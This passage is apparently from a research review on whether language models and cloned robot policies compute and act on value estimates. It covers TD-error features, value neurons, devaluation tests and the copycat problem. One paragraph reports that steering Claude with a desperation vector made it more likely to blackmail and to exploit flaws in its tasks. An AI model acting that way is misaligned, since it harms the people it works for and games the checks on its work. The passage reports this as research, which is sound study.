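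These interventions provide evidence of the second grade, since the output depended on the feature. The control could have been stronger, because the researchers chose the comparison feature for its low correlation rather than for being as active as the TD feature. Zeroing a rarely active feature changes little in any case.

The game also comes closer than most experiments to showing the third grade, because Llama's own choices determined what it saw next and how many points it earned. But the prompt describes the model as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" whose goal is to get as many points as possible. A good predictor of text would continue this prompt with the choices such an agent would make. Llama may therefore compute something like values because they help it predict that agent's choices.

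Demircan and colleagues could test this by changing the character in the prompt. If the prompt described a player who loves oranges and ignores points, a pure predictor should choose the orange even when the apple is worth more points. A network whose own choices depended on points would tend to choose the apple despite the description. The researchers did not run this comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the network chooses actions to earn points or predicts a player who does.

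Demircan and colleagues don't specify whether they used the base version of Llama 3 70B, which was only pretrained, or the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further on example answers and human preferences. The base version is more likely, because they use Meta's name for it, write that the model was only trained to predict the next token, and prompt it with plain text to continue, which suits a base model. If they did use the base version, their result is the best evidence so far that pretraining alone can produce a value-like computation that affects a model's output.

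### Predicting a Q-learner's moves

For the second task, the researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a fixed goal in a 5-by-5 grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other move. Llama received a text record of an agent's positions, moves and points and had to predict the agent's next move at each step.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew longer. The agent's moves becoming more regular could have explained this, so the researchers kept the moves the same and replaced the points with random values of 1 and −1. Llama then predicted the moves less well, which shows that it had been using the points. In another control, removing the points made little difference while the agent was still exploring but made later predictions worse.

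Swapping the plus and minus signs also made Llama's predictions worse, but less than removing the points did. If Llama used the points only as a measure of what is good, reversed points should have hurt its predictions more than missing ones. But with the signs swapped, the goal is still the only place with a different number, so Llama could use the points to locate the goal without treating a higher number as better.

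Llama's features correlated most strongly with the Q-values of the agent that had produced the record. The researchers chose four features from different blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Zeroing them significantly worsened Llama's predictions, while zeroing the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect.

A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, in which Llama looks up what the agent did in the same position in its best episode so far. In the small grid, this look-up rule predicted the agent's moves about as well as Llama did, so the researchers tried a 7-by-7 grid with a random starting position in every episode. The rule's accuracy fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves, and its features matched Q-values more closely than they matched values from the look-up rule.

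These are the agent's values, and Llama uses them to predict what the agent will do. If early bad luck had led the agent to undervalue a good route, Llama would predict the agent best by representing the same mistaken value. The grid experiment is therefore good evidence that a predictor can compute values, but not that it bases its own choices on them.

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both played the two-step game worse than Llama, and the Q-learning model predicted their choices less accurately. The correlations inside the networks were similar to those in Llama, and the grid results closely matched.

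### TD errors without rewards

The third task involved no rewards. The researchers arranged 15 words in a network of three clusters, with each word linked to four others. They moved through the network at random and gave Llama the resulting list of words, such as "cake, horse, gift, horse, woman". Each word has four equally likely successors, so the best possible accuracy at predicting the next word is 25%. Llama came close to this limit after about 100 words and averaged 24.3%.

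TD learning can help here because it can forecast things other than reward. The *successor representation* records, for each state, how often the learner should expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. The learner can update it with an error that has the usual form:

error = visit now + γ × expected visits from the next state − expected visits from this state

In this temporal-difference error, a visit to a state takes the place of the reward. Some features in Llama correlated with the error at up to 0.60, while the correlation with a simpler measure, how surprising each word was given the links seen so far, reached only 0.18. When the researchers zeroed the feature that best matched the error, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

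No word in the list was better than any other, and Llama received no reward for reaching one. A feature that resembles a TD error can therefore be used for prediction alone, much as dopamine in rats signaled errors in predicting neutral cues. Researchers can call such a feature part of a value estimate only if they also show that it forecasts something like reward. The features in the two-step game and the grid meet this condition because they tracked points.

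Demircan and colleagues suggest that next-token training may produce such features because an estimate covering several future steps summarizes the structure of a situation, which can help predict the next token.

### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

Other researchers have looked for a model's forecasts of its own success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. If the model would succeed in 7 of 10 attempts from that point, the value is 0.7.

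Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate value, the expected future reward, from the activations in a single layer. They used TD learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe worked about as well when they kept only the inputs with the largest weights, which made up less than 1% of the layer's activations. They call the neurons that produce these inputs *value neurons*.

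Accuracy here is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model will answer correctly than to one it will get wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models to state their confidence gave only 0.52. Using the length of the question as the score gave 0.62, and for the smallest model this beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how difficult the question is. After the model had finished its answer, the probes scored above 0.8 in most cases.

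*Dopamine neurons* track changes in this value from one paragraph to the next. The researchers estimated the value at the end of each paragraph by having the model finish its answer many times from that point and counting how often it succeeded. If success rises from 3 attempts in 10 to 8 in 10 after a paragraph, the TD error for that paragraph is about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, again from a small fraction of the activations. One activation in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

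The average relationship was weaker than these examples suggest. When Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.15.

The dopamine probe was still useful for guiding a search. A program had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest probe score. Average accuracy on the MATH500 problems across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random. The program makes this value-based choice using information from inside the model. The experiment doesn't show that the model makes such choices when it writes on its own.

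### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo depends on its value neurons by zeroing the top 1% of them in one layer. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. The table shows its accuracy after the researchers zeroed the same number of neurons chosen in different ways. The next-token neurons came from a probe trained on next-token prediction instead of reward. Wanda is a method for choosing which parts of a network to prune.

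| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

The damage in layer 2 was much greater on reasoning than on factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on the GSM8K math problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

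Value neurons clearly affect the model's output, but the model may not use them as an estimate of value. Oil pressure predicts whether a car will finish a rally, and draining the oil will stop the car, but the oil is not an estimate of the car's chances. Similarly, some activations may predict success because they carry information the model needs to solve the problem. The result in layer 5 suggests this, because accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a policy that lost only its estimate of success should still solve some easy problems.

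A general disturbance to the model could also explain the difference between reasoning and recall. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a mistake in any step ruins it. If the disturbance raised the error rate per step from 0.6% to 2%, the share of problems the model solves would fall from about 74% to about 36%. The same disturbance would barely affect a one-step answer about a fact.

Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that value neurons may overlap with numbers that are unusually large throughout the model. They ran four more controls on unusually large or influential parts of the network. The most damaging lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller effect than removing value neurons in the same layer. This makes it less likely that size alone explains the result,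 but it doesn't show what the neurons do.

### How much comes from pretraining

The model in the removal experiment had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Several other models in the study were instruction-tuned. Such training scores a model's own answers, so it could create or strengthen a forecast of success. Evidence from these models therefore can't show on its own that prediction training produces value estimates.

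Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. They trained value probes on all three and measured how much the selected neurons overlapped. Of the top 1% of neurons in the base model, roughly 44% were also in the top 1% for the first tuned model and 45% for the second. Chance would give about 1%. The two tuned models shared only about 38% with each other. This suggests that both inherited much of the arrangement from pretraining.

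The comparison supports the first grade of evidence for a base model, because the probe could decode value-related information before any reinforcement learning. It doesn't provide the second grade, because the researchers did not remove the neurons from the base model and measure the effect. Xu and colleagues also justify their search with the identity that lets logits be treated as Q-values, but that identity holds even for an untrained network.

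In 2026, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small instruction-tuned model to move through a maze of emoji, where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. They compared the activations for moves that led to each and found a direction in the network that also distinguished right from wrong answers to math questions. Steering the model along this direction changed the sentiment and confidence of its text. The direction had similar effects in the model before the maze training, and Han and colleagues trace it back to the version with only pretraining. Reinforcement learning seems to have used a distinction between things going well and badly that the model had already learned from text.

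### Whose values they are

Much text describes people for whom things go well or badly, and a model needs to keep track of them to predict the text. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examines whether recent experiments have found states in language models that play the role of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A feeling is different from a forecast of reward, but with both it is hard to tell whether the state belongs to the model or to someone the model represents.

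Williams reviews an Anthropic experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories about characters with 171 different emotions and used its activations to construct a vector for each emotion. The main dimension along which these vectors varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Strengthening the desperation vector while the model acted as an assistant made it more likely to resort to blackmail and to exploit flaws in its tasks.

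The researchers then looked for emotion representations specific to the assistant and found no significant ones. The model uses one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and it reuses both sets for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. The vector that makes the assistant act desperately therefore also helps the model write a desperate character.

In another experiment that Williams discusses, Ren and colleagues gave models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. Probes on twelve models predicted these preferences with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% of a model fitted directly to the answers. This shows that the probes can predict what a model will report about a conversation, but not that the same information guides the model's choices during one.

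Williams argues that the experiments don't adequately separate feelings from preferences, judgments about what is good, feelings attributed to others, and role-play. The same alternatives apply to value estimates. A pretrained model that represents how well a chess player is doing may use that representation to predict the player's next move. When a user asks the model to play, it may use the same representation to predict what a good player would do. Its moves would then depend on estimated value, but only because it was prompted to play as someone who cares about winning.

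## What devaluation tests can show about a cloned policy

The situations covered in the demonstrations mostly determine whether a cloned policy stops pressing a lever once the food it delivers becomes worthless. Stopping would therefore not by itself show that the policy forecasts what a press will bring.

### One lever and three clones

Suppose a rat can press a lever for food at each step. It presses 90% of the time when hungry and 10% of the time when full. Engineers train three networks on records of this rat, then let each network operate the lever for the rat.

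The first network learns only from records of the hungry rat. The second learns from equal amounts of data from the hungry and the full rat, and its input includes a gauge showing which state the rat is in. The third learns from the same records as the second, but without the gauge. Cross-entropy training pushes each network towards the rat's average press rate across situations that give it the same input. The table shows how often each network presses after training. In the last column, the rat is hungry again, but the experimenter has made the food worthless by pairing it with nausea.

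| Who works the lever | Rat hungry | Rat full | Rat hungry, food linked to nausea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Clone of the hungry rat | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Clone with a gauge | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Clone without a gauge | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A clone trained only on a hungry rat's behavior keeps pressing after a meal because its data contain only one press rate. If the data also include the much lower press rate of a full rat, a clone with a hunger gauge nearly stops pressing after a meal, while a clone without one can only learn the average of the two rates.

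If the first network also had a gauge that read "hungry" throughout training, the records would not determine what it does when the reading changes. For example, suppose the network presses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−b − wh)), where h is 1 for hungry and 0 for full. The weights b and w both start at 0 and receive identical updates, so training leaves each at about 1.1, which gives a press rate of 90%. When the gauge changes to full, wh becomes 0 and the rate falls to 75%. If the engineers had coded hungry as 0 and full as 1, w would have stayed at 0 and the rate would have stayed at 90%. A modest decline after devaluation can therefore result from how engineers coded an input.

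Hidden hunger is an example of a general limit on imitation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behavior cloning can fall short of the demonstrator when the demonstrator acts on something the imitator can't observe. *LTM* (2026) describes a real case in which a robot had to move a requested number of objects out of a box, but a single camera image didn't show how many it had already moved. A cloned policy without memory tended to keep picking until the box held about as many objects as had usually remained in the demonstrations. It moved the right number in 11% of trials, compared with 83% for a version with memory.

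### Sensitivity copied from the demonstrator

The clone with a gauge passes the usual test, in which the experimenter feeds the rat, but it has only copied the press rate that the rat's own evaluation produced at each reading. If the records had come from an unusual rat that pressed 10% of the time when hungry and 90% when full, the same training would have produced a clone that pressed more when full, with the same loss.

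Failing the test is also inconclusive, because an agent that acts on a stored value keeps pressing after the outcome is devalued too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may also reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal, and therefore starts with ordinary capability tests.

Robots can inherit a response to failure in the same way. *MEM* (2026) reports that cloned policies without memory keep repeating a failed grasp, while policies with memory try something else, such as a different grasp height. The researchers trained them to do this on demonstrations in which people stepped in after a failure and showed a better approach.

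The language model Centaur, which was fine-tuned to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, is a similar example. One of the experiments, the two-step task, measures how much people plan through the consequences of a first choice and how much they just repeat choices that were rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur reproduces the range of human behavior between these two strategies without an explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices by planning. Centaur could still have learned such a mechanism in training. Successful imitation would match human behavior on this task in either case.

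### Outcomes and combinations missing from the data

A better test uses an outcome that the demonstrator never faced, such as the one in the table's nausea column. The rat stops pressing, but the clone with a gauge keeps pressing because the gauge still reads "hungry". Even a clone that received a description of the nausea would have no recorded response to copy.

New combinations of familiar conditions can distinguish the two explanations more clearly. Suppose a rat has two levers. Normally the left one gives chocolate and the right one gives vanilla, but sometimes the experimenter swaps the flavors and a light signals the change. The rat has filled up on one flavor and presses for the other. The training records cover three of the four combinations of lever arrangement and filled-up flavor.

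| Levers | Rat is full of | Rat presses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Chocolate | Right |
| Normal | Vanilla | Left |
| Reversed | Chocolate | Left |
| Reversed | Vanilla | Not in the records |

In the missing case, the levers are reversed and the rat has filled up on vanilla. An agent that works out what each lever gives will press right, for chocolate. A simple clone that adds up the influence of each condition will press left, because in its data each condition alone moved the rat from right to left.

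A network that pressed right would have combined the state of the levers with the rat's appetite. That is much better evidence of choice by outcome than stopping after a meal, although the network might still be predicting what a rat would want. It is also hard to be sure that a language model's training data lacks a particular combination. The web contains many stories about people who lose their taste for a food that made them sick, so an experimenter would have to invent both the foods and the reasons for avoiding them.

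### Robots that reach for the old place

No published experiment seems to run the classic devaluation procedure on a cloned policy. The closest tests use vision-language-action models, which developers train largely by imitation to control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Asking for a different object makes the old one worthless for the task, and moving the requested object changes which action reaches it.

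*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a very simple version of this test. The researchers put one object on a table, such as a bottle of ketchup, and asked the robot for either that object or one that wasn't there, such as mustard. When asked for mustard, the robot should have left the ketchup alone. In 20 attempts for each pairing, the policies picked up the object almost regardless of the request.

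In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), researchers changed the fruit named in an instruction, and the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and swapped the fruit with another object, the arm grasped the correct object in only 3 of 18 episodes.

Such failures did not show up on the widely used LIBERO benchmark because its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the tasks and found that success could fall from over 90% to zero. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the dressing. These policies resemble the clone of the hungry rat. If a scene always comes with the same request in training, the network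 can match the demonstrations without learning how a different request should change its actions.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of the error by recording where six policies first closed the gripper. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another, five policies went almost every time to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The researchers then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the place that matched the scene's original task, so the request made little difference. The other three had learned to connect an object's name with a location, and went to where the newly requested object had been in training, though π0.5 did so only in most episodes.

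The researchers found two routes from the instruction to the arm in π0.5. One passes through the part of the network that processes the image, and the other, the direct route, bypasses it. By a stricter count, which excluded reaches that a memorized location could explain, π0.5 succeeded in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced the successes to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

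One route pulls the arm to the usual place and the other pulls it to the object. This resembles competition between a habit and a goal-directed system, but finding the object doesn't involve estimating its value. The researchers changed the object's location and the request, and never reduced the value of a requested object.

Instructions can also conflict with the record of choices a language model has to continue. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task description in four experiments with an order always to answer "J". A model that obeyed would have predicted the human choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than specialized cognitive models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions. A more charitable reading is that the record showed people choosing other answers as well,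 and a good predictor of those people should discount an order they evidently weren't following. In another condition, they removed everything except the sequence of choices, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks, so past choices alone can predict a good deal about the next one.

### The copycat problem

Relying on past actions can lower the loss and still ruin a cloned policy. Suppose the clone without a gauge also receives an input showing whether the lever was pressed at the previous step. Hunger lasts for many steps, so a press suggests that the rat is still hungry. In the records, the rat presses 82% of the time after a press and 18% of the time after a pause. Using this input reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.47.

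When the clone works the lever itself, the previous press is its own, so it carries no information about the rat's hunger. The clone presses in streaks averaging five or six steps, pauses for about as long, and so presses half the time whether the rat is hungry or full. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) similarly analyzes such cases as the effect of a hidden cause that links the demonstrator's earlier and later behavior.

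Research on this problem began with driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to start braking, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives better.

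The paper also discusses earlier results from driving in a video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one with the path covered about half as much distance as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The network with the lower loss drove worse, which would be odd if the loss were a reward for driving well.

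*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "copycat problem" for cloned policies that learn to repeat the previous action. Suppose a driver is recorded for 100 frames, braking at a red light for the first 50 and accelerating for the rest. Repeating the previous action correctly predicts 98 of the 99 frames after the first, but a policy that does this will never start moving from the light.

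The researchers tested for copying in six simulated robot bodies. They cloned policies that received the two latest observations, then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six cases, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Some clones of a running robot never started to move. A walking robot fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it.

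A copycat policy resembles a habit in that past actions make the same action more likely regardless of outcome. But a new situation can trigger a different habit, while a copycat policy tends to repeat its most recent action even when the situation has changed. The demonstrator needn't have acted out of habit. The driver at the light may have decided afresh in every frame and kept reaching the same decision.

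Copying can also distort a devaluation test. A copycat that starts with the lever up will rarely press, and an experimenter who tests it only after making the food worthless might conclude that the devaluation had reduced its pressing. The same policy would press just as rarely for food the rat still wanted, so the experimenter needs to test it both with and without devaluation, from the same starting position.

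The problem persists in newer work, but in different forms. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) gave the car new destinations in recorded traffic scenes with one second of history. An imitation-trained planner reached its goal in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the modified ones. Part of the drop occurred because the planner followed its most probable path without taking the new destination into account, which is unrelated to copying. When it instead followed whichever predicted path ended nearest the goal, it succeeded 31% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of runs and the share that left the road from 9% to 27%.

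Removing the copied input may not help. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy relied on the last velocity command it had received. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Some recent policies have nearly the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that policies with long histories fail to capture how later actions depend on earlier ones, and trains them to predict past actions as well as future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that predicting past actions doesn't always help.

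### Testing for the pursuit of a low loss

Making food worthless tests whether a policy responds to the value of food. It can't show whether a network pursues a low training loss, because a network could ignore food and still choose actions that make its next input easier to predict. Nobody knows how to make a network indifferent to low loss, the way a meal makes a rat indifferent to food, but an experimenter can change which action leads to predictable text.

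Suppose a language model runs a help desk by writing either REPLY or HOLD. Operators in its training data wrote REPLY 95% of the time. After each choice, the system prints a 100-digit tracking code that nobody reads. The code after HOLD is always the same, so it adds almost no loss once the model has learned it. The code after REPLY is random, so it adds about 2.3 nats of loss per digit, or 230 in total. A model that imitates the operators will write REPLY about 95% of the time, while one that pursues a low total loss will write HOLD. The experimenter then swaps the two codes. The imitator should keep writing REPLY at the same rate, because the operators' choices didn't depend on the codes, while the model that pursues a low loss should switch to REPLY.

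The experimenter would first have to check that the model can predict which kind of code follows each choice. The prompt also mustn't suggest a character who likes tidy codes, because a predictor would then also favor HOLD.

Murphy and Kinniment, in a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested a related test for models with only pretraining. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, followed 9,999 times by ordinary English and once by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". A model that gives up accuracy now for easier predictions later would favor the symbol after "this". If ordinary text has an average loss of 2 per token, choosing the symbol adds a loss of about 9.2 once and avoids a loss of nearly 200 over the next hundred tokens. A model that only predicts the next token would give the symbol a probability of about 0.01%. Murphy and Kinniment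 did not run this test, which would require searching an enormous training set. The test would have to measure the probability of the symbol itself, because a model that continues a string of a's may only have learned that such strings go on.

Anticipating later text is different from steering towards easy text. A comment on the post describes GPT-3 completing a sentence about a fierce orange animal from India and preferring "a" to "an", apparently because it anticipated "tiger". Murphy replied that anticipating the noun helps the model predict the article, so it gives up no accuracy. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) examines a further possibility it calls pre-caching, in which a network computes information at one token that is useful only for predicting later ones. Pretraining can encourage this because the loss on later tokens also adjusts the computations at earlier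 ones. But pre-caching can't change which tokens come later during pretraining.

Murphy and Kinniment's experiment on steering used toxic text. They asked models to choose at random between two answers, labeled "A" and "B", one toxic and one harmless. Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four fine-tuned versions, called InstructGPT, leaned towards the label of the harmless answer. This could mean that the text that would follow the label influenced the models' choices. But the researchers later realized that a model might also avoid a label just because it appears next to toxic words in the prompt. OpenAI had trained most of the fine-tuned versions on human-written answers and on model answers that people had given the highest rating, so the preference may reflect people's judgments about which answers to train on.

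Krueger and colleagues ran what are still the clearest tests of whether a learner sacrifices accuracy to make later predictions easier. In these tests, ordinary gradient descent almost never did so. They deliberately chose extremely simple tasks, because a learner that misses an opportunity in a complicated task may lack the capacity or training to find it. However, their tests examine how a learning method behaves during training, and a pretrained language model has already finished training.
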